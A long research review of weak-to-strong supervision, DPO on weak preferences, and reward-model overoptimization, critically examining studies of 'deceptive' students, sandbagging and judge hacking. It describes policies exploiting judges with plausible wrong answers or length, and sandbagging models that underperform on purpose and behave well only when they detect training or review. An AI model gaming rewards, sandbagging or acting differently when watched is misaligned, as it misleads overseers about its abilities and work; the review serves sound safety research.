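The confidence loss, reverse KL, selective training and the agreement filter all rely, to different degrees, on the student's own first answers. They assume that where student and supervisor differ, the student is more likely to be right. (Trust functions avoid this by relying on the supervisor's activations, and selective training relies on it only where the student expects to be right.)

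Across the whole set of questions, the assumption holds exactly when the student is more accurate than its supervisor, because any difference in accuracy comes from the questions that only one of them gets right. But the assumption can hold overall and fail on one kind of question. A student that is better at science than its supervisor may still be worse at judging which of two replies a person would like. The confidence loss would then preserve the student's mistakes about people's preferences along with its correct answers about science.

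There is some direct evidence of this kind of failure. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 Anthropic project in which AI agents looked for better ways to train on weak labels. One method, which models the supervisor's errors, had a PGR of 0.78. The paper also reports that an idea that relied heavily on the student's untrained answers worked on math but failed on code, where those answers were much weaker.

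A developer without correct answers cannot easily check the assumption, because of the limit on unlabeled data that Li and Cai proved. EleutherAI's experiments led it to a similar practical conclusion, that even if a model generalizes in the right way, somebody has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

EleutherAI expects that a student that keeps relabeling its own training data will eventually settle on whatever rule is most prominent to it, even if that rule is unrelated to the task. On the political statements that Canavan and colleagues tested, the student would probably have settled on political leaning.

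The hardest errors to remove are those that student and supervisor share. Li and Cai show that comparing several supervisors does not expose an error that all of them make. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the weak label is 0.3 and the student's probability is 0.2. Plain fine-tuning would at least pull the student up to 0.3. With α at 0.75, the confidence loss sets the target at 0.075, so the student becomes more certain of the mistake. When Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's verdict into the prompt, the confidence loss recovered very little on average. A student that shares a human supervisor's misconceptions could start in much the same position.

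## Preference training on a weaker model's choices

The students described so far mostly learned to give short answers. A language model also has to write, and nobody can list every possible response in advance, so developers often train it on a judge's choices between two responses to the same prompt. If the judge is a weaker model, its choices are the weak labels.

RLHF learns from such pairs through a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs.

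### How training on fixed pairs works

DPO treats the change in a response's probability during training as its reward:

reward = β × log (probability now / probability before training)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The difference between two rewards gives the model's estimate of what the judge would choose:

chance that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

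Training raises this chance for whichever response the judge chose. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the chosen response four times as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely. Their rewards are then 0.69 and −0.69, and the chance is 0.8. Each pair pushes on the model in proportion to 1 minus its chance, so this pair's push has dropped from 0.5 at the start to 0.2.

If the judge had wrongly preferred the other response and the model had still shifted the same way, the push would be 0.8. As in plain fine-tuning, wrong labels push a model hardest when it has already learned to rank responses well.

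The training described so far makes the model copy the weaker model's choices, but the pairs cover only a tiny share of the responses it could write. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), gives a small example in which a prompt has only three possible responses. One recorded preference favors the first response over the second, and another favors the second over the first. The loss is lowest whenever these two responses are equally likely. The model can therefore give each of them 50%, or give both 0% and put 100% on the third response, which nobody judged.

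They also trained Pythia models on people's comparisons of summaries, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the resulting summaries. As the models moved further from their starting point, their summaries got better and then worse. The models with the most freedom to move peaked after about a quarter of the data. DPO is known to exaggerate a preference for length, and the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, relied on length much more than those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion and deteriorated soonest. This is some evidence against the conjecture that larger students pick up more of a judge's errors, although here the training comparisons came from people and the models were all small.

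DPO therefore falls between copying and exploitation. The model can drift toward responses that nobody judged, but the judge makes all its choices before training begins, so the model gets no feedback on which of those responses the judge would mistakenly prefer.

### A harmlessness task with a competing goal

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examines where a student model's errors fall when it learns from a weaker model's choices but also has a conflicting goal. (These are not the Yang and colleagues who filtered math solutions.) Most of the supervisors were GPT-2 models from 2019, so the study is dated, but later papers still cite it as evidence that strong models deceive weak supervisors.

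The task was to pick the less harmful of two responses. Yang and colleagues split 12,000 pairs into three equal parts. They used the first to train each model on correct labels, had the supervisor label the second to train the student, and tested all the models on the third. The students ranged from larger GPT-2 models to Mistral 7B, with extra tests on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They trained some students as reward models and others with DPO or, more often, SimPO, a similar method that corrects for response length.

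Each student learned harmlessness from the weak labels in three versions of the training:

- **No conflict:** the student learned only from the weak labels.
- **Explicit conflict:** whenever the student ranked the more harmful response higher, an extra loss term pushed it further in that direction.
- **Implicit conflict:** the student also learned from 4,000 pairs in which people had marked the more helpful response.

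A second goal usually costs some accuracy on the first, and Yang and colleagues wanted to know which answers the student would lose. They counted a model as knowing a pair if, after training on correct labels, it gave the less harmful response a probability of at least 0.75. They argued that a student under its supervisor's control should lose accuracy in this order:

| | Supervisor knows the pair | Supervisor doesn't know it |
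|---|---|---|
| Student knows the pair | Third | Last |
| Student doesn't know it | Second | First |

The last group matters most, because the student could have got these pairs right and the supervisor cannot tell that it didn't. Their deception score is the share of the lost pairs that fall in this group:

deception score = lost pairs that only the student knows / all lost pairs

A pair is lost if the student ranks it correctly without the conflict and wrongly with it. For example, if 200 pairs are lost and 80 of them are pairs that only the student can rank correctly, the score is 80/200, or 0.4.

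In the reward-modeling tests, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, mainly with the smallest supervisor. The score was higher with more capable students and lower with more capable supervisors. The pattern was the same in the SimPO and DPO tests and at other thresholds from 0.70 to 0.85. A weaker conflict lowered the score. Because of the computation required, Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

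They then tried to bring the score down. Placing an intermediate model between the supervisor and Mistral 7B consistently lowered it, but not by enough to solve the problem. Training the student only on pairs that the supervisor had ranked correctly and with confidence did not help, and giving less weight to labels the supervisor was unsure about made little difference.

### How the score can rise without deceit

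Even a student with no aims would get a positive deception score. If the conflict made it lose correct answers at random, some of the lost pairs would be ones that only the student could judge correctly.

Yang and colleagues recognized that this group of pairs grows as the student gets stronger, which by itself raises the score. For one supervisor, GPT-2 XL, they found that the score grew faster than the group, and they concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

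But a simpler mechanism could also make the score grow faster. A student trained on weak labels should be least confident where its supervisor was unsure or wrong, because the labels there were poor evidence. Any competing goal would change those answers first.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The supervisor knows half of the test pairs. On those, the student ends up giving the right answer a probability of 0.85, and on the rest it ends up at 0.55. The second goal then lowers every probability by 0.1. The student still gets the first half right, but falls to 0.45 on the second half and loses all of those pairs. The score then depends only on how many of the lost pairs the student would have known after training on correct labels:

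| | Weaker student | Stronger student |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lost pairs it knows | 30% | 70% |
| Pairs only the student knows, as a share of all pairs | 15% | 35% |
| Deception score | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The score rises by 40 points and the group by only 20, even though the second goal affected both students in exactly the same way. (In proportion they grow equally, so this example would not explain a score that outpaced the group in that sense too.)

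The one case that Yang and colleagues describe in detail fits this account. The prompt asked about ways to steal electricity, and the models had to rank a harmful answer against one that suggested legal help with energy costs. After training on correct labels, the supervisor gave the harmless answer a probability of 0.43 and Mistral 7B gave it 0.99. When Mistral was trained on weak labels instead, it gave 0.53, barely favoring the harmless answer, and adding the helpfulness data lowered this to 0.30. Most of the drop came from the weak labels, before the helpfulness data introduced a competing goal.

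The results of the attempted remedies are also consistent with this explanation. An intermediate model is accurate on some pairs that the supervisor gets wrong, so it can give the student better labels for them. Filtering out the supervisor's mistakes also removes the kinds of pairs that are hard for the supervisor, so the student may remain unsure of them. That would explain why filtering failed, although the failure is evidence against the idea that the student simply reproduces wrong labels.

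Yang and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own no-conflict tests, which compared students trained on weak labels with the same models trained on correct ones. They again found more of the worrying errors as the gap grew. They acknowledged that a stronger student knows the right answer to more of the pairs its supervisor mislabels, so inherited label errors could produce the same pattern, and that they could not fully separate this from active deception. They introduced the competing goal partly to avoid this problem, since the no-conflict student has already absorbed the label errors. Comparing against that student removes answers that weak labels had already made wrong, but not answers they had only made less certain.

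The category of pairs the supervisor "doesn't know" also combines pairs it is unsure about (for example, 0.5 confidence in the correct choice) with pairs it gets confidently wrong (for example, 0.1). A student that makes mistakes on the latter may simply have learned what its supervisor believes.

### Blind spots in four training pipelines

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, by Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), separates these two situations. The supervisor was a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The researchers took 15,000 pairs from each of the PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF datasets and split them the same way Yang and colleagues had.

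Each of the two models learned through either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL), which gives four pipelines. In SFT, a model learns to write the preferred responses. In RL, it learns from a reward model, as in RLHF. None of the pipelines used DPO.

To test a model on a pair, Osooli and colleagues compared how likely it was to write each of the two responses, averaged over the words, and turned the difference into a confidence between 0 and 1 in the better response. Their measure of "blind-spot deception" is the share of the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong (confidence below 0.25) while the supervisor is unsure (between 0.25 and 0.75). A broader measure also counts the errors on which both were confidently wrong.

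| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student's training | Student variance | Blind-spot measure | Broad measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.014 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RL | 0.016 | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | SFT | 0.014 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | RL | 0.088 | 45.7% | 48.6% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.025 | 2.3% | 13.8% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | RL | 0.041 | 16.2% | 23.8% |
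| HH-RLHF | RL | SFT | 0.025 | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RL | RL | 0.050 | 7.3% | 30.0% |

In six of the eight rows, the supervisor was also confidently wrong on more than half of the errors in the broad measure. These look more like inherited or shared errors than like a student exploiting its supervisor's uncertainty. The exceptions are the two rows with the highest blind-spot figures.

The variance column shows how much the student's confidence varies. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot measure (p = 0.001), and the correlation was still 0.89 after Osooli and colleagues removed the extreme PKU-SafeRLHF result. Covariance, which measures whether the student's and supervisor's confidence rise and fall together, had a correlation of 0.60, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Osooli and colleagues suggest that high variance could be an early warning.

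I would not rely much on this correlation yet. It is based on eight results, which Osooli and colleagues acknowledge is very few, and the training method could explain much of it. In all four direct comparisons, the student trained with RL had both higher variance and a higher blind-spot figure than the one trained with SFT. The two measures are also linked arithmetically, since a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 cannot be confidently wrong.

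Osooli and colleagues also derived a limit on the student's error:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit between the two models is 2, the student's error is at most about 13.3. The earlier inequality gave a limit of 3 for the same numbers because it assumed, in effect, that the student's disagreements with the supervisor are corrections. They may instead be new mistakes, so in this inequality more disagreement raises the limit. This higher limit had a correlation of 0.83 with the blind-spot measure.

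A more basic problem is that the students ranked the pairs about as well as chance. They were wrong on between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs, and guessing would give about 2,500 errors. Because the students' confidence was so weakly related to the right answer, their confident errors are weak evidence that they err selectively. The test may also be a poor measure of how a student behaves, because a model can write safe responses of its own and still rank two given responses badly.

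### Does the student have aims of its own?

Both research groups use the word "deception" for a count of errors. *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment*, from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, defines deceptive alignment more strictly, as an AI having misaligned goals and using strategic deception to achieve them. Neither group's score measures goals or attempts to mislead. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the supervisor finished its labels before the student's training began and never reviewed the student's answers, so those answers could not have deceived it. In the explicit conflict, the researchers' loss term rewarded the harmful choices.

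Osooli and colleagues state that their measure identifies risky regions but does not prove strategic intent. It also doesn't account for whether the student could have ranked a pair correctly after training on correct labels, so some of the errors counted as "deceptive" may come from ignorance.

Later papers have interpreted these results less carefully. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of negotiations between language models, says the rise in the score suggests that a gap in intelligence creates an incentive to deceive. Lang and colleagues, who developed selective training, write that weak-to-strong deception exists and could undermine a student's reports of what it knows. The experiments support the narrower claim that a competing goal tends to do damage where the supervisor is least able to notice it. That is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on the supervisor to find the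 damage, whatever causes it.

To find out whether aims are involved, researchers would have to separate the supervisor that wrote the labels from the one that checks the work. Suppose that supervisor A cannot recognize drug slang and supervisor B cannot recognize financial scams. Train a student on A's labels, then give it new questions and tell it which of the two will review its answers. A student that inherited its errors and one that behaves well only where it expects a check would go wrong in different places:

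| | A will review | B will review |
|---|---|---|
| Student that inherited A's errors | Errors on drug slang | Errors on drug slang |
| Student that behaves well only where checked | Errors on drug slang | Errors on scams |

The two students look the same when A reviews. The existing experiments resemble that column, because the score is based on the blind spots of the same model that wrote the labels. Only the second column distinguishes the students. The researchers would also need to train a copy of the student on correct labels, to confirm that it can recognize both slang and scams.

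It would also help to look at what the student says about its work, because a model that inherited a mistake has no reason to hide it. *When Agents Collude* (2026), which uses a weaker, honesty-trained model to supervise stronger ones, measures harmful actions, deceptive reports about them, and whether the deception persists under follow-up questions.

If the student's errors did not change with the reviewer, the student might have no such aims, or it might just have ignored what it was told. The experiment therefore needs a comparison student known to hold back. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) uses such models, trained to underperform on purpose ("sandbag") on math, science and coding problems. Weak supervision could reliably bring out their full ability when it combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

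According to the summary from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, neither method was reliable alone. Fine-tuning fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, and reinforcement learning without fine-tuning almost always led to reward hacking, another name for exploitation. Even the combination worked only if the models could not tell training from deployment. Models that could tell the difference could perform well in training and continue underperforming afterward. The two-reviewer experiment is meant to detect this behavior, and here the researchers knew its cause because they had introduced it themselves.

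The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes that the sandbagging came from narrow fine-tuning and may be more superficial than deception a model learned on its own. The tasks were short and single-step, and the tests could not distinguish honest failure from sabotage. A two-reviewer experiment that caught such a model would show that the method can detect crude cases, but it might still miss subtler ones.

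## Optimizing a policy against an imperfect reward model

In the preference experiments, the weaker model made all its choices before training began. A reward model trained on those choices can score any response, including kinds that nobody compared, and a policy can learn to write whatever scores highest. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models, so they left open how much damage the models' errors would do.

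A student that copies a supervisor's error repeats it only as often as the error's trigger appears. Optimizing a policy against a reward model makes the trigger appear more often whenever the reward model scores it too highly.

### A rare error that pays well

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores every response perfectly except the one in 1,000 that contains some odd feature, such as an invented quotation from an expert. These responses are of average quality, 0, but the reward model gives them a 5.

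This reward model would look nearly perfect in a test on random pairs of responses. Only one pair in 500 includes the feature, and the model ranks about half of those pairs correctly by chance, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

Best-of-*n* sampling, the simplest way to optimize against a reward model, draws *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one response has the feature is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If one does, that response almost always scores highest, because the best of 1,000 ordinary responses scores only about 3.2.

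| Responses to choose from | Chance that the feature is available | Average score of the chosen response | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 5.0 | 0.0 |

True quality peaks somewhere between 100 and 200 responses, then falls back to where it started. The reward model's score rises throughout, so it does not reveal the decline.

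Reinforcement learning can do the same thing gradually. In an idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(strength × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this as a stand-in for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. At strength 1, the feature goes from 0.1% of responses to 8%. At strength 2 it appears in 75% of them, and at strength 3 in 97%. Average true quality is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. (A real training run has to stumble on the feature before it can reinforce it. If it samples 64 responses per step, that takes about 16 steps.)

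A second reward model scores every response as its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. It picks the better of two random responses only 75% of the time. But the response it scores highest out of 10 has an average true quality of 1.1, rising to 1.8 out of 100, 2.3 out of 1,000, and 2.7 out of 10,000. Its picks become better than those of the "99.9% accurate" reward model somewhere between 100 and 1,000 responses.

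True quality keeps rising here, but more slowly than the score. The general rule, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is that when quality and error are independent, normally distributed and both average zero:

expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The two variances are equal in this example, so the chosen response's true quality is on average half its score. Selection rewards both quality and luck. A lucky response doesn't help the policy find other high-scoring responses, but a feature that reliably earns extra points does.

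### Definitions of reward hacking

Researchers mostly call this problem reward hacking or overoptimization, and they often explain it by Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, define a proxy gap for each response:

proxy gap = true reward − proxy reward

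Reward hacking occurs, in their terms, when optimization shifts the policy toward responses that raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2022 that compares whole policies. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. Very few proxies are unhackable under this definition. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the result, a nontrivially unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

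Both reward models in the example are hackable by this definition, including the one with random errors. That model gives a higher score to a policy that always gives the same response, with quality 0 and a random error of +3, than to a policy that always gives a response with quality 1 and no error. But best-of-*n* sampling with this reward model never lowers quality on average. The definition concerns which policies exist, but a developer also needs to know which ones training is likely to reach.

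Researchers therefore look for measurable signs, such as true reward falling while proxy reward rises or a judge accepting a growing share of wrong answers. The second can happen even while the policy is still improving.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as a policy optimizes against a reward model. Measuring true quality with people would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score as the true reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. All of these were GPT-3 models, so the numbers are dated, but many later studies use the same design.

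They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original policy, and took the square root, *d*. For best-of-*n* sampling, KL is ln(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Choosing from 100 responses gives a KL of 3.6 and a *d* of 1.9, and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9 and 2.4. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: true reward = *d* (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: true reward = *d* (α − β ln *d*)

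Here α is roughly how quickly true reward rises at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2, or about 150 responses, with a gain of 1. The gain falls to zero at *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million responses. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

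Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before true reward fell. In reinforcement learning, α barely depended on the size of the reward model.

If all the reward model's errors had been independent and normally distributed, true reward would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

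One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked the response it scored highest, and a larger model's scores were treated as the truth. Given 10 responses, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked a response about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The tornado's true score was −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a true score of 0.55. The larger model's scores can also be odd, since it rated the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle.

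A common safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early. It raised the proxy reward at a given distance but did not measurably improve the true reward there. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A limit on distance also treats good and bad changes alike. In the worked example, a policy that always wrote the overrated feature would have a KL of ln(1,000), or 6.9, the same as a policy that wrote only its best 0.1% of responses. The average quality would be 0 for the first policy and about 3.4 for the second.

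Another safeguard is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this *k* times adds β*d* ln(*k*) to the true reward. Retraining does not reduce the losses that α captures, such as those from independent random errors.

Earlier work was less successful at describing the effect of more training data. Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, studied this with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, the proxy reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter policy generated the responses. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward that best-of-*n* could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln(M), so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

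They also proved a limit on the improvement in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2*p*M))

σ is how much true reward varies between responses, K is the KL budget, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is scarcer, data or freedom to move, sets the limit. Letting the policy move much further than the data supports therefore adds risk without raising the ceiling.

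When Aouad and colleagues randomly changed a third of the labels, the peak still grew in the same way, though the curve fit the data less closely. The distinction between random and systematic errors would predict this. However, they only selected and reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

### Whether stronger policies exploit more

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a policy's size made little difference to how much it exploited the reward model's mistakes. They optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, 100 and 500 times the size of their 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. They saw similar results with a reward model of 3 billion parameters.

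This complicates the claim that strength alone increases exploitation, though a comparison of only two sizes cannot rule out a trend. In the worked example, the damage depends on how often the policy happens to write the feature and how much the reward model over-rewards it. A larger language model does not necessarily write the feature more often than a smaller one.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that more capable policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. They trained policies on nine hand-written proxy rewards, each a plausible but flawed version of the true one, in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes care and an Atari game. They varied the policies' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation, as well as training time, the precision of the policies' actions and the quality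 of their observations. Five of the nine proxies led to a loss of true reward, and in four of those the policy's behavior changed abruptly at a certain size.

In one traffic simulation, the policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true goal includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small policies learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Most of the proxies studied were positively correlated with the true reward, even among the behaviors of a fully trained policy.

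The three traffic cases are the most convincing, and some of the others are more debatable. In the epidemic simulation, the larger policy kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low by acting early. It scored worse only because the true reward included a political penalty for imposing rules before people saw a need for them. In the diabetes simulation, the larger policy scored worse because it used more insulin and the true reward measured the patient's expected costs, but it also reduced the patient's health risk, and many doctors would prefer it.

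The studies by Gao and Pan can both be right. Pan and colleagues' policies had to learn to act from scratch, and a small policy may be unable to carry out the exploit at all. Once a policy is large enough to do so, its behavior changes suddenly. Gao and colleagues' policies were pretrained language models, and even the smaller one could probably write the kinds of text that its reward model overrated. On this view, extra capability matters much more when it makes a new exploit possible than when weaker policies already produce the exploit occasionally.

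More recent evidence on policy size is closer to Gao's result. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a verifier model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers separately. As training went on, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had started marking as met since the last check and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

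With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and a policy with 7 billion parameters, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% on the medical questions and rose by about 25 points. Changing the verifier made far more difference than changing the policy's size. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, compared with roughly 80% for GPT-4o-mini. With it as the verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

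Greater capability can increase exploitation, but it can also reduce it if the policy becomes able to earn the reward by doing the task properly. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding models a specification and a set of visible tests, then checks their programs with hidden tests. Strong and weak models both pass nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones do much better on the hidden tests. Even the strongest models pass fewer hidden tests than visible ones. A weak model that cannot build the whole program may still satisfy the visible tests one at a time. *SpecBench* compares finished models, not policies during training.

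### A policy that overtakes its judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the closest experiment to the step that Burns and colleagues left out. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of human raters. The researchers trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style math problems, with a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the share of its eight votes that the solution won. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

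When the judge solved the problems itself, it got 66.7% of the validation set right. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge never changed, but it got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones because the policy had moved toward wrong answers that the judge accepts.

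Kenton and colleagues compared this with debate, in which a second copy of the policy critiques each solution before the judge decides. The critic's reward is the share of votes against the solution.

| Training signal | Peak validation accuracy | PGR, measured from the judge's own 66.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 0.56 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 0.76 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

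(Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, because they measure from the peak of training with the judge alone.)

Accuracy stayed near its peak under debate, which is the more useful result. With the judge alone, a developer would have to stop optimizing at the right moment and would need correct answers to find it. The same problem arises with overfitting to weak labels, but it is more dangerous here because the reward keeps improving as the policy gets worse.

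In early runs of debate training, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think that without such limits, debate training probably teaches models to exploit the judge by default.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find the stopping point without a panel of stronger judges. They measure how much less likely the policy is to write a given answer when it cannot see the list of criteria. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the criteria require. With the weaker verifier, the gap stopped shrinking or began to grow partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the verifier's own score kept rising to the end or very near it. The signal has so far been reliable in one family of policies, and it requires written criteria.

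### The judge's accuracy and the size of the gap

Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. They found that weakening the judge further made reward hacking happen faster, and that another round of debate could offset this. But a weaker judge is both less accurate and further behind the policy in capability, so either could be the cause.

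Wang (2026), not the Wang of the survey, tried to separate the two in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* The study tested 12 pairings of policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with judges (0.6 to 8 billion) on grade-school math problems. The judges did not have the correct answers. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 61% of the test problems before this stage of training. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

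| Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Wrong answers the judge accepts, start → late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.70 | 55% → 99% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% |
| Correct answers as the reward | | | 65% |

Training against the judges produced no detectable gain in accuracy, though training with correct answers did. Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to accept fewer of the new wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69). The capability gap between judge and policy predicted this less well (−0.30, which could be chance). In one comparison, a policy whose judge was 6.3 times its size exploited the judge 2.6 times sooner than a policy whose judge was 4.9 times its size. The first judge was less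 accurate than the second.

These results suggest that the judge's accuracy is the explanation, but 12 pairings were too few to formally separate it from the other one. Only the 0.6-billion-parameter judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so Wang does not consider it a clean test of a weak judge. A judge's size also doesn't reliably predict how well it resists exploitation. Of three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen model resisted best, the Llama model was in between, and the OLMo model barely resisted.

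The exploits were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution. The exploits contained no trick phrases, so a filter for strange-looking text would have missed them.

The same pattern appears in image generation. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on pairs of pictures that people had compared. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its caption, agreed with people on only 60% of pairs, while the best reward model agreed on 88%. Training an image generator on CLIP's score alone raised that score by 7.3% over 400 steps, but two separate models of human preference scored the pictures 2.8% and 4.4% lower than before training.

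A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test still doesn't reliably predict the quality of a policy optimized against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and evaluated the resulting policies with a separate 32-billion-parameter model. Larger judges produced substantially better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But judges that reasoned before answering produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, although they were more accurate on the fixed test. The reward model in the worked example fails for a similar reason. A test on typical responses gives little information about rare ones, which are the responses that optimization tends to find.

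An error in a reward model matters only if it changes which responses score highest. A judge that gives every answer one point too many has a large error, but a policy gains nothing from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this by training a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scores every output. Flaws did no harm when the checker still ranked the outputs correctly, and one of the checkers that did so was a language model judge.

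Some training runs show no exploitation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains a policy on a judge's probability that each answer is right, after adjusting these probabilities to match how often such answers are right. With a policy of 1.7 billion parameters, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy over 25,600 samples per run. The judge slightly underrated answers, so the policy had little overrating to exploit. This is a mild test, however, because the runs were short and the policy was small. A larger policy might still find answers that the judge overrates.

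### When a model also measures the true reward

Several of these studies cannot measure the true reward exactly, so they use a stronger model's scores in its place. This works only if the policy does not find errors that the stronger model shares with the judge.

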